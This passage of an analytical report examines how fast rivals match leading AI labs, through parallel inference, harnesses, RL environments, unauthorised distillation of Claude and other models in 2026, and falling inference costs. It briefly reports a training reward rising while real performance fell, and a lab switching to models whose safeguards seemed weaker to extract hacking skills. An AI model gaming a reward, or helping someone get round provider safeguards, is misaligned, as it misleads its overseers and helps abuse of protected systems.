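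Larger developers adopted the approach during 2025. Hariri and colleagues list Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, and Alibaba's Qwen3, which lets users switch reasoning on and off. They also list projects such as Hugging Face's Open-R1, which published training data and code.

### Parallel attempts

The leading labs then sold versions of their models that make several attempts at once. OpenAI introduced a Pro mode for o1 on 5 December 2024 and described it only as using more compute. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described the Pro setting as using parallel compute. xAI launched Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents side by side, on 9 July 2025, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to subscribers on 1 August. Judging by these dates, rivals took seven to eight months to offer a comparable product, about twice as long as DeepSeek took to match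 o1.

The technique itself probably didn't hold rivals back. Researchers had published voting over repeated attempts well before o1, and any developer could run it on an existing model. But a lab may reasonably wait to offer it until enough customers will pay several times the normal price. These launch dates probably reflect product decisions more than the time a rival needs to learn the technique.

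Outsiders can also run extra attempts with models they did not train. On 3 February 2026 the best score on ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the ARC-AGI puzzles, was 72.9%, from a system Johan Land had built on other companies' models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had led in December with about 54%.

Land's short lead ended on 12 February, when Google announced that an upgraded Deep Think had scored 84.6%. An outsider's harness can be ahead of every lab for a while, but the labs can improve both the model and the harness. Land also depended on companies that set the price of each call to their models and could end his access.

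### What a harness is worth

ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra show more clearly how much a harness can matter, because they compared the same model in two harnesses. ARC Prize ran them on 3 September 2026, the day Astra launched, using ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments by acting in them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness, which lets a company use its own features.

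OpenAI's extra features manage what the model keeps in its context during a long run. That matters in this kind of test because an agent that has discovered what a button does will need that information a hundred moves later. ARC Prize uses the lower figure to compare companies. The 37-point difference doesn't count as progress in the model, which was the same in both tests, but a customer who uses OpenAI's features gets the better system.

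Whether a company can keep such an advantage depends partly on where the software runs. Customers can inspect a harness that runs on their own computers, and a competitor can rebuild it from a description. If the lab runs the feature on its own servers, outsiders see only its effects, but they still learn that better context management helps a great deal on long tasks and can start building their own version.

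The match between harness and model is probably harder to copy than the code. A lab can train its model with RL inside the harness that customers will use, so that the model learns when to save a note or call a tool. The same harness might then help a rival's model much less. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) lists innovations specific to a firm's combination of models, hardware and agent software among those that may not spread. In Teece's terms, the match is a specialised asset. It loses value if the next generation of models can manage long records without help, and ARC Prize's two scores don't show how soon that might happen.

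### Larger training runs and better environments

R1 is the best evidence that rivals can copy the method quickly, but it dates from a time when RL was cheap. R1's reasoning training cost about a twentieth as much as its base model, V3. For Grok 4, xAI apparently spent as much on RL as on pre-training. A lab doing the same with a base model as cheap as V3 would have to pay about 19 times what R1's reasoning training cost, and the leaders' base models have cost far more than V3. The published recipe still helps such a lab, but it no longer makes the training affordable.

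RL also needs tasks that a computer can check. DeepSeek concluded that the method depends on hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute. R1's rating in programming contests was 2029, compared with 1134 for V3, but on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software, the score rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%. DeepSeek explained that it had not used RL on a large scale for software repair because checking a repair takes a long time, which slows training. It also left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because their correctness was too difficult to determine.

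Building the checks takes work. DeepSeek gathered 5,151 problems from the contest site Codeforces and 2,504 from a similar site, AtCoder. Neither site publishes its tests, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated candidate tests. It then discarded the tests that rejected correct solutions and, from the rest, chose those that caught wrong ones. To train a coding agent, a developer needs a complete working copy of a software project, tools the agent can operate and a way to judge the final state. Researchers call this set-up a training environment, and a lab may need a great many of them.

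Training against a weak check can make a model worse. When DeepSeek trained against its helpfulness grader, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming problems fell. A lab that has spent two years finding and fixing such faults has better checks, which a rival can't reconstruct from the finished model. But this advantage is smaller in fields that already have good tests, such as formal mathematics, and it could also shrink if a supplier sold the same training environments to several firms.

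### Engineering knowledge and secrecy

Some of the knowledge concerns settings that seem minor. DeepSeek found that too low a cap on the effect of each attempt cut off useful learning, while too high a cap could make training unstable. More randomness in the model's word choices suited the first round of reinforcement learning but produced incoherent text in the second. DeepSeek also tried the method on a model with 30 billion parameters before the full-size run. It published these findings, so later developers did not have to pay for the same experiments. If the leading labs publish less, each rival has to repeat more of the failures at its own expense, and each failure costs more in a larger run.

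Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure the value of such private knowledge in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They gathered 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with estimates of their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Their regression divides each score, expressed as log-odds, into four parts: training compute, progress shared by all developers in that period, a fixed amount for the developer, and a residual. A developer that does better than its compute and release date predict has a positive fixed amount, which they call its secret sauce.

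Mertens and colleagues estimate that ten times the training compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. At that rate, Microsoft's advantage over small developers (1.41) equals the effect of about 60 times as much compute, and DeepSeek's (0.28) equals the effect of 2.3 times as much. Differences between developers account for about 14% of the variation in scores across all the models. They infer that techniques may spread more slowly than people often assume.

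Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Between the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, GPT-4.5, training compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while progress shared across the field was worth a factor of 7.5. Proprietary technique mattered more for small, cheap models, where it did about as much as shared progress to reduce the compute needed for a modest score. If that pattern still holds, a rival with the chips can come close to the leader without knowing its proprietary techniques.

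The estimates are least certain for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the companies that matter most here. Their estimated advantage is equivalent to roughly 9 to 13 times the compute, but the standard errors are almost as large as the estimates, so the data don't establish that these labs had any special efficiency. Many of the figures for their training compute are also outside guesses. Developers also applied their own knowledge unevenly. Within a company, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, perhaps partly because some models specialise.

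Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute those models use to answer. Their main figures therefore describe the period of ever larger pre-training runs and don't show how well a lab can protect its RL methods. When they added the ten excluded models back, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still more than any other factor. This is consistent with technique mattering more in reasoning models, but ten models are too few to be strong evidence.

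Fogelson and colleagues accept that firms may hold back data, algorithms and agent software, which could slow developers trying to catch up. They argue that, on measures where performance has a ceiling, these developers still catch up in the long run unless shared progress stops altogether. A customer choosing a model this year may care more about the delay than about whether rivals eventually catch up.

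Mertens and colleagues' definition of "secret sauce" also covers more than secrets. It includes using stronger models as teachers, so a developer that trained its models on a competitor's answers would look unusually efficient in their figures, even if it had discovered nothing of its own.

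## Training on a rival's answers

A developer that trains on a stronger model's outputs gets some of the benefit of that model's training without repeating it. This is a problem for a lab that relies on inference scaling, because the lab pays for the chips its model needs to work through a hard problem at length, but a customer who buys the result once can use it to train another model.

### What the student learns

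In distillation, the developer of the weaker model, the student, sends prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the replies. Training software then takes the student through each reply one token at a time and adjusts its weights to make the teacher's next token more likely. For a reply of n tokens y_1 … y_n to a prompt x, the software minimises

loss = −[log p(y_1 | x) + log p(y_2 | x, y_1) + … + log p(y_n | x, y_1 … y_{n−1})],

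where p is the probability that the student gives to each token. If the student already gave the teacher's next token a 50% chance, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. If it gave the token only 5%, the token adds 3.0 and the correction is larger. Pre-training works the same way, except that people wrote most of the text.

The teacher's owner can see the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, perhaps 60% to one and 30% to another, and can train the student to match those probabilities. An outsider usually sees only the token the teacher picked, so it needs more examples to learn the same thing.

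A lab can use a rival model's replies for more than imitation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against a rubric, and such grades supply the reward for RL. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese lab Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests. Good tasks and reliable checks are hard to reconstruct from a finished model, but a rival with access to that model can have it write some.

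### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number between 0 and 999, so a student model trained only on questions and answers gets at most three digits per problem and no indication of how to reach them. The teacher's chain of thought may run to thousands of tokens and include its first approach, the correction of an error and a final check. Each step is small enough for the student to learn. The answers to old exam problems are also public, so a rival gains little by asking the teacher for them.

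Reasoning traces also teach a student how to use a larger inference budget. The first reasoning models improved largely because they learned to use longer chains of thought, and traces show how to do this. This may be why the s1 researchers could double their model's AIME score with only 1,000 examples. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* also says that traces can contain information missing from the final answer.

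Hiding the reasoning trace protects a coding agent less than it protects a model that answers exam questions. Customers can usually see the files the agent edits, the commands it runs and the test results, which reveal much of how it worked. When OpenAI studied how distillation transfers hacking skills, it used final responses, tool use and reasoning summaries as its baseline, because users can normally see them.

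### Where students fall short

A student model learns from its teacher's answers to a chosen set of prompts. On tasks unlike any of those prompts, it has to rely on its own pre-training. Training on 100,000 solved algebra problems won't teach a model about a rare chemical reaction it never learned about, though it may pick up the teacher's confident way of working through a question.

Long tasks are harder still, because the examples seldom cover what to do after a mistake that the teacher would not have made. The student therefore gets little practice at recovering from such mistakes. If it makes one on 1% of steps, it gets through 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

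Developers can correct much of this by keeping only the answers that pass a check and then training the student with RL, in which it learns from its own attempts. DeepSeek did both when it built R1. A model it trained mostly on checked answers from an earlier-stage model scored slightly higher on the AIME than that earlier model. This was a favourable case, because teacher and student were the same size and the exam resembled the training questions.

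Students therefore don't always stay behind. A lab that imitates a rival's model but also uses RL on checkable tasks isn't limited to the rival's level, because its RL reward comes from the checker. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that Chinese companies distil American models and "can never get ahead of us", as the Associated Press reported in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). That is a reasonable expectation for a lab that only imitates.

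It is less clear how widely the gains spread. Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the harvested exchanges contain little about either subject, but it published no figures with this claim. The claim may still be compatible with poor performance on unfamiliar tasks, since a way of working through problems should carry over to a new field more easily than facts do.

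### Distillation with and without permission

Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Developers also train on the outputs of open-weight models whose licences allow it. The dispute is over companies that use the same training process on a competitor's model against its terms of use. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank that works on American technological competitiveness, treats authorisation as the key distinction in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026.

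### The allegations of 2026

OpenAI made the first accusation of the year in a memo of 12 February to the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* (2026), the memo accused DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on American labs. Eleven days later Anthropic alleged that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each made up of one request and the model's reply. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

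Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence, using technical records of the requests and in some cases evidence from other companies. The requests concentrated on coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, which Anthropic considers Claude's most distinctive strengths. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

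Anthropic's September report gave much larger numbers for later campaigns. The table lists the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to each company. The daily averages are those exchanges divided by the number of days in each campaign, assuming that Alibaba's and Moonshot's campaigns ran through all three months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
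| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These figures add up to about 190 million. They cover such different periods that the totals are a poor guide to who extracted most intensively. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. SCSP's total is lower, at least 44.8 million, because it combines only Anthropic's February and June disclosures. The June figure, 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba, covers 22 April to 5 June, so it overlaps with the 151 million.

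The number of exchanges also differs from the number of training examples. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, presented the replies as Kimi's, and saved at least some of them for training. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work, helping to build its training systems. A lab can also get training data without querying Claude itself. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors, but it gives no total.

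The US government joined in on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They say distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and has significantly shortened their development times and lowered their costs.

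The advisory is broader than Anthropic's reports because it covers several American providers, but some of its details are hard to reconcile. The agencies list a dozen models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. One is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek later updated both models, which may explain some of the entries, but GPT-5 still falls outside the stated period. For Moonshot, the list includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download.

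### The replies from China

China's Commerce Ministry responded the next day. National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026) prints a translation. The ministry called the accusations baseless and without legal foundation, and described distillation as a neutral technique that model companies everywhere use, including American ones. It accused Washington of a double standard, saying that American companies' own reports show them distilling Chinese models extensively. It also objected to unfair terms in some American companies' user agreements, such as broad geographical restrictions, and said that security agencies were using state power on behalf of private firms. It said China would take countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

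A Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress in AI to its own technological strength, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The ministry's argument is strongest on the technique, which even Anthropic calls legitimate. Its comparison with American companies is weaker, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight and their developers let others build on them, whereas Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. The ministry did not address the alleged fraudulent accounts or the claim that Chinese labs passed customers' requests to Claude.

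The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February (Babu, *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*), nor did DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai to the Associated Press in September. The closest DeepSeek has come to addressing the question for R1 is its earlier acknowledgement that its web training data included answers from OpenAI's models. Training on those answers would be an indirect form of distillation, which any developer that trains on recent web pages does to some extent.

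### The defences

In 2024, OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning. Claude now summarises its reasoning too, which makes a saved transcript less useful for training. Providers also look for accounts that seem to be part of a coordinated campaign, ask suspicious customers to verify their identity, and run classifiers that block attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic shares technical evidence with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities, because a campaign spread across several providers can look harmless to each of them.

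NSA, CISA and FBI recommend similar measures and a more drastic one, which is to subtly alter replies when a provider suspects distillation so that the data is less useful. The risk is that the provider wrongly suspects an honest customer, who could complain about a blocked request but may never notice a slightly worse answer.

OpenAI tested its defences with automated attackers that tried to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt. It reports that these attacks worked 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra as first released, and 0.2% of the time against the better-protected GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker would still succeed about once in 500 tries, so the low rate helps most when the provider also makes repeated attempts expensive or closes the attackers' accounts.

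The largest claim comes from Anthropic, which wrote in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, that early evidence suggested a reduction of around 90 to 99% in the data that distillers harvested. Reuters reports in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* that this estimate is based on the number of reasoning tokens extracted, which was 10 to 100 times lower than before. The French technology site KultureGeek points out in *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* that Anthropic made the measurement on its own platform, that no independent auditor has checked it, and that it can't show whether distillers went to other providers.

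Even if the estimate is right, distillers may still get enough data. A 90% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave about 15 million, and a 99% cut would leave about 1.5 million. DeepSeek used roughly 800,000 examples in the main fine-tuning stage of R1. The comparison is rough because exchanges and reasoning tokens are different units, but Anthropic itself says that distillation gave significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Distillers also lose quality when they can no longer choose the best transcripts from a huge pool, and token counts don't measure that loss.

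Anthropic has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic to defend Claude against distillation, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Its classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but that could still mean up to 10,000 errors in ten million. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests since late September, which discourages repeated attempts but will annoy customers flagged by mistake.

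### How much of the rivals' progress distillation explains

The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development goes much further than the claim that it happened. The volume of requests shows that the labs thought the data was valuable. Measuring how much it helped would require training the same base model with and without the harvested data and comparing the results. Only the labs concerned could do this, and neither the agencies nor Anthropic offers equivalent evidence.

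Their strongest evidence concerns particular models. Anthropic says that Alibaba used reasoning transcripts from Claude to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and the agencies name Claude Fable 5 as a significant source of data for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Given this evidence and the focus on coding and tool use, distillation likely improved recent Chinese models in those areas.

The case is weakest for R1, the model that first made the gap look small. Its base model may have gained some ability from OpenAI answers on the web, and the agencies say that DeepSeek was already extracting data in late 2024. But R1's large improvement in mathematics came from RL on questions with checkable answers, without another model's reasoning to imitate, and DeepSeek began working on that method before o1 appeared.

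With distillation, a lab still pays most of the cost of building a frontier model. Pre-training a large model takes trillions of tokens, and the agencies put the amount extracted in the billions. Anthropic's later counts imply more. If each of the 190 million exchanges held 2,000 tokens, an average chosen only for illustration, the total would be 380 billion tokens, still far fewer than a pre-training run uses. Rivals therefore need their own data and chips for the base model. This fits Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute mattered most at the frontier, although their data mostly exclude reasoning models.

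In its February post, Anthropic defended American export controls. It argued that Chinese labs' rapid progress doesn't show that the controls have failed, because that progress depends in significant part on American models. It also argued that large-scale extraction requires advanced chips. The first argument is plausible, but the second is less convincing for fine-tuning alone, since DeepSeek put the cost of creating R1's fine-tuning data at $10,000. Anthropic also benefits from the controls, because they limit its competitors.

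SCSP, which favours stronger protection against distillation, is more cautious than the agencies. It acknowledges genuine Chinese engineering gains and warns that the convergence in scores doesn't establish its cause. Its chart shows the American lead on Epoch AI's index of more than 50 benchmarks falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then growing to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the alleged campaigns to "at least" late 2024, when most of the narrowing period had already passed, and the lead widened while the campaigns continued. The chart can't rule out a large effect, because the campaigns may have started earlier and the American labs may simply have improved faster in 2025. But it is evidence against the idea that more distillation reliably means a smaller gap.

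On this evidence, distillation has probably saved rivals time and money, especially on coding agents, but it is unlikely to account for most of their progress.

### What effective defences would do to the lag

If distillation matters and the defences hold, rivals should take longer to match each new American model. The effect would probably first appear in models released in 2027, because Anthropic introduced several of its measures only between late August and October 2026, and rivals still have the transcripts they collected earlier.

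The lag should grow most for coding agents and tool use, where the campaigns were concentrated, and least in contest programming and formal mathematics, where a rival can train against exact checks. A similar lag across all subjects would suggest another cause, such as a shortage of chips. Rivals might also keep pace by spending more to build the tasks and graders they had previously obtained from Claude, and a chart of scores would not show that expense.

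An unchanged lag would be harder to interpret. It could mean that distillation had never mattered much, or that distillers had switched to another teacher model. Anthropic says Zhipu, for example, gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable and turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's leading model, because its staff judged their safeguards weaker. Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was still the most capable open-weight model at hacking that a US government centre had assessed, according to The Tribune. Other labs can also distil open-weight models, so one lab's successful extraction may help labs that never send a request to Claude.

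Models that the public can't use offer a better test. Anthropic offers neither Mythos Preview nor Mythos 5 to the general public, and by September 2026 it had seen no distillation attempts against either. If rivals match Mythos about as quickly as they matched Anthropic's public models, they can keep up without distilling the leader's best model. The test would work only for abilities that no public model had reached in the meantime, since rivals could have learned any others from a public model.

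## How fast a given level of performance gets cheaper

A rival that knows the method and has a comparable model still has to pay for the compute behind every answer. How long this expense protects the leader depends on how quickly the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls.

### Why gains from inference could stay expensive

A lab can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but its inference costs grow with every answer. Ord argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) that inference costs "can't be made up in volume".

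He supported this by estimating how much of a reasoning model's improvement comes from using more tokens. He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. From the reasoning model's scores at several token budgets, he estimated how it would have scored with the older model's budget. He credited RL with any gain at that budget and longer reasoning with the rest. On a set of hard mathematics problems, RL added 6 percentage points, and longer reasoning, with up to 30 times as many tokens, added another 28. The split was 9 and 15 points on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and 4 and 45 on a mock AIME exam. Longer reasoning therefore accounted for 63% to 92% of the improvement.

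If Anthropic had already improved the starting model in other ways, RL's share would be even smaller. But Ord studied only one model from one company and could not compare successive generations of reasoning models, in which RL may contribute more.

### Epoch AI's reply

In February 2026, Epoch AI agreed that the cost per use can be significant at first but doubted that this lasts. Ord's analysis of what models cost to run covered only models that were the best available at release, so it missed how much cheaper the same performance later became.

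Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Its example is a score of about 27% on FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach that score at high reasoning effort. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at low effort. Each GPT-5.2 token cost roughly three times as much, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. At that pace, it would fall about fivefold in a year.

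But OpenAI made both models, so the example shows how fast a leader can cut its own costs. A rival benefits only from the savings it can obtain or reproduce.

### Where the savings come from, and who gets them

The cost of an answer is the number of tokens multiplied by the cost per token. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT explain in an online post that the cost of a token depends mainly on how many parameters the model uses to produce it. More parameters require more arithmetic and more data from memory.

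**Smaller models.** A lab can distil a large model into a small one, or train a small model on much more text than would be efficient if only training compute mattered. It can also build a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters at a time. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute. This can't continue indefinitely, because below some size a model fails to learn rare and complex tasks however much text it is trained on. Epoch AI adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that they do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

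The leader has an advantage because it can distil its own best model without restriction, while a rival needs a strong teacher of its own, an open-weight model or unauthorised access. But much of the progress reaches outsiders. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures.

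Labs can cut costs by training a model to reach the same answer in fewer reasoning steps. For example, Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning much less wordy than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The ability to reason briefly is stored in the model's weights, and labs that hide the reasoning also hide most of the evidence of how they shortened it. Rivals can see that a competitor uses fewer tokens, but they have to do the training themselves, so this saving probably stays within one firm longer than the others.

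**Faster serving software.** In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than having the large model write them one at a time. Caching stores earlier calculations, so the model needn't process the same text again for every new token. Researchers have published these techniques, and companies that host open-weight models use them. Other techniques, such as combining many customers' requests into one batch, only work well with enough traffic, so a small lab that knows them may still save less.

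**Better chips.** Gundlach and colleagues assume that the hardware cost of a given amount of computation falls by about 30% a year. This may understate the savings for inference, which also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Both figures include growth from selling more chips, so only the gap between them, a factor of about 1.8, suggests that newer chips suit inference better. Any firm that can buy these chips gets the benefit.

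The prices of open-weight models can help estimate how much of the total progress spreads. Any company can host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to cost, and a falling price should mostly reflect techniques and hardware available to everyone. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of 4.6 a year for open-weight models and 5.3 for all models. On a mock AIME exam, the factors were 4.7 for open-weight models and 11.7 for all models.

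They attribute the difference to falling profit margins on closed models. It could also come from efficiency gains that closed labs kept to themselves, and we can't tell the two apart from prices alone. The AIME estimates are uncertain, with 90% ranges of 1.9 to 11.3 for open-weight models and 5.3 to 25.9 for all models. For a rival without access to a leader's private techniques, the open-weight rate is the safer guide.

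Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, excluding hardware improvements, better algorithms cut the cost of a given level of performance about threefold a year. They count smaller models and better training data as algorithmic improvements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives this estimate half the weight in its calculation of efficiency progress, but notes that the estimate is much lower than other measures.

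Leading labs can cut the price of a given level of performance much faster on their own products. The newsletter Latent Space relayed a comparison of two OpenAI models on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51, matching the flagship GPT-5.4's score from about four months earlier, at roughly a thirteenth of the price per token. The newsletter warns that developers train on public benchmarks to some extent. Even so, a rival that took four months to match GPT-5.4 at its original price would have had trouble selling the result, because OpenAI's price for that level of performance had already dropped.

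### Why the estimates differ so much

Published estimates of how much the price of a given level of performance falls each year range from less than twofold to more than seventyfold. Most of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring the prices of different things.

Gundlach and colleagues priced whole tests. They multiplied the tokens each model used by its price at the time, taken from archived web pages from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

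log(price of the test) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · time,

where logit(score) is the logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score, and β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price at a constant score. Their main estimates, the 5.3 and 11.7 above, use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. With every model included, the fall was 3.8 times a year on GPQA Diamond and 7.0 on the mock AIME. On SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, they had only 13 data points, too few to rule out that prices hadn't fallen at all.

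The rate also depends on how hard the level is to reach. The price fell by a factor of 31 a year among models with the highest GPQA Diamond scores, but by a factor of 1.7 among those with the lowest.

*The Plunging Price of Thought* (September 2026), by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, tracks the cheapest model able to reach each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and puzzles, counting the tokens it used. Epoch AI summarised the result as a 13-fold fall in price each year. For example, o3 answered GPQA Diamond questions for an average of $0.30 each, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question. That score was 81.25% correct answers, according to Pplware's Portuguese summary, *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*.

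The cost of a given level of performance fell fastest soon after a model first reached it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the fall averaged 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. Over a year, those rates would cut costs about 75-fold and 5-fold, which may explain why studies of new and old capabilities disagree. Emberson and Roodman suggest an untested explanation, that the first lab to reach a level can briefly charge a premium until competitors arrive. If so, part of the early fall came from shrinking profit margins, and the lab's own costs fell more slowly than its prices. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that costs fell faster on tests without randomised elements, which suggests that developers had trained models for some of those tests.

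Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate is the highest, a 73-fold fall per year in the cost of running the Artificial Analysis index. It is very sensitive to the method. Giving more weight to the more precisely measured trends produced a 32,000-fold fall per year, because o1 was so expensive when it appeared that any later model looked extremely cheap. Without the score threshold that o1 distorted, the weighted figure dropped to 27-fold.

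At the other end, *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates the price per token across the whole market, including models that are poor value. Its November version adjusts 21,024 list prices for quality and finds that they fell about 40% a year (a factor of 1.7) between January 2025 and July 2026. Individual models' prices fell only 7% a year, so nearly all of the fall came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. Half of the fall came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Quality-adjusted prices didn't fall at all from January to July 2026.

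The price per token can mislead about the cost of a result. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath example, tokens became about three times more expensive while the result became three times cheaper. The opposite happens when a model with cheap tokens reasons at great length. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but withdrew the result reported in the paper's first version. Zhu had applied token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to earlier months, so the data can't show whether task prices rose or fell. The index also depends on which benchmarks define quality. Without six that showed signs of having leaked into training data, it fell only about 30% a year.

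For a rival working out when it can afford a particular result, the lowest cost of completing a whole task matters more than the average price of a token. The estimates from Epoch AI and from Gundlach and colleagues are therefore more useful here, but both rely on benchmarks, where small models tend to look better than they are in ordinary work. A 5- to 10-fold fall in cost per year is a reasonable working range for well-tested skills, but probably too fast for work unlike any public test.

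### Larger budgets and larger tasks

Part of the rise in inference spending comes from models attempting tasks that would also take a person longer, rather than from spending more on a given task. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, draws this distinction in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* and proposes measuring the cost of a model's work as a share of what a person would charge for it.

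Suppose a person charges $100 an hour and an AI model completes one-hour jobs for $5 each. A new model that completes eight-hour jobs for $40 each uses eight times the compute per job, but still costs 5% of the human price. Another new model might complete the same eight-hour jobs only by making hundreds of attempts, at $600 per job, or 75% of the human price. Redwood Research would call only the second case inference scaling. That kind of improvement can't happen many times, because the model would soon cost more than the person, but the first kind can continue for as long as labs can train models to handle longer tasks.

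Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with exceptions such as the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is a judgement, because the data it used to illustrate the argument were invented. One test is whether the cost of running models grows faster than the length of the tasks they complete.

Gundlach and colleagues, however, found that the cost of achieving a record score rose 3- to 18-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, the mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified. The questions stayed the same, so larger tasks can't explain the increase. Roughly half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending, but the share was much smaller on the other two tests.

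If the leader got its result by giving a large inference budget to a model that a rival can match, the rival can wait for the cost to fall. But if the result came from a model that can work reliably for eight hours, the rival has to train such a model first, and a larger inference budget may not make up for lacking one.

### When a $50,000 result becomes affordable

Epoch AI imagines the first AI model able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model perfectly, at a cost of $50,000. Suppose a rival can spend only $500 on the task. If C is the cost today, B the rival's budget and r the factor by which the cost falls each year, the wait in years is

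t = log(C / B) / log(r).

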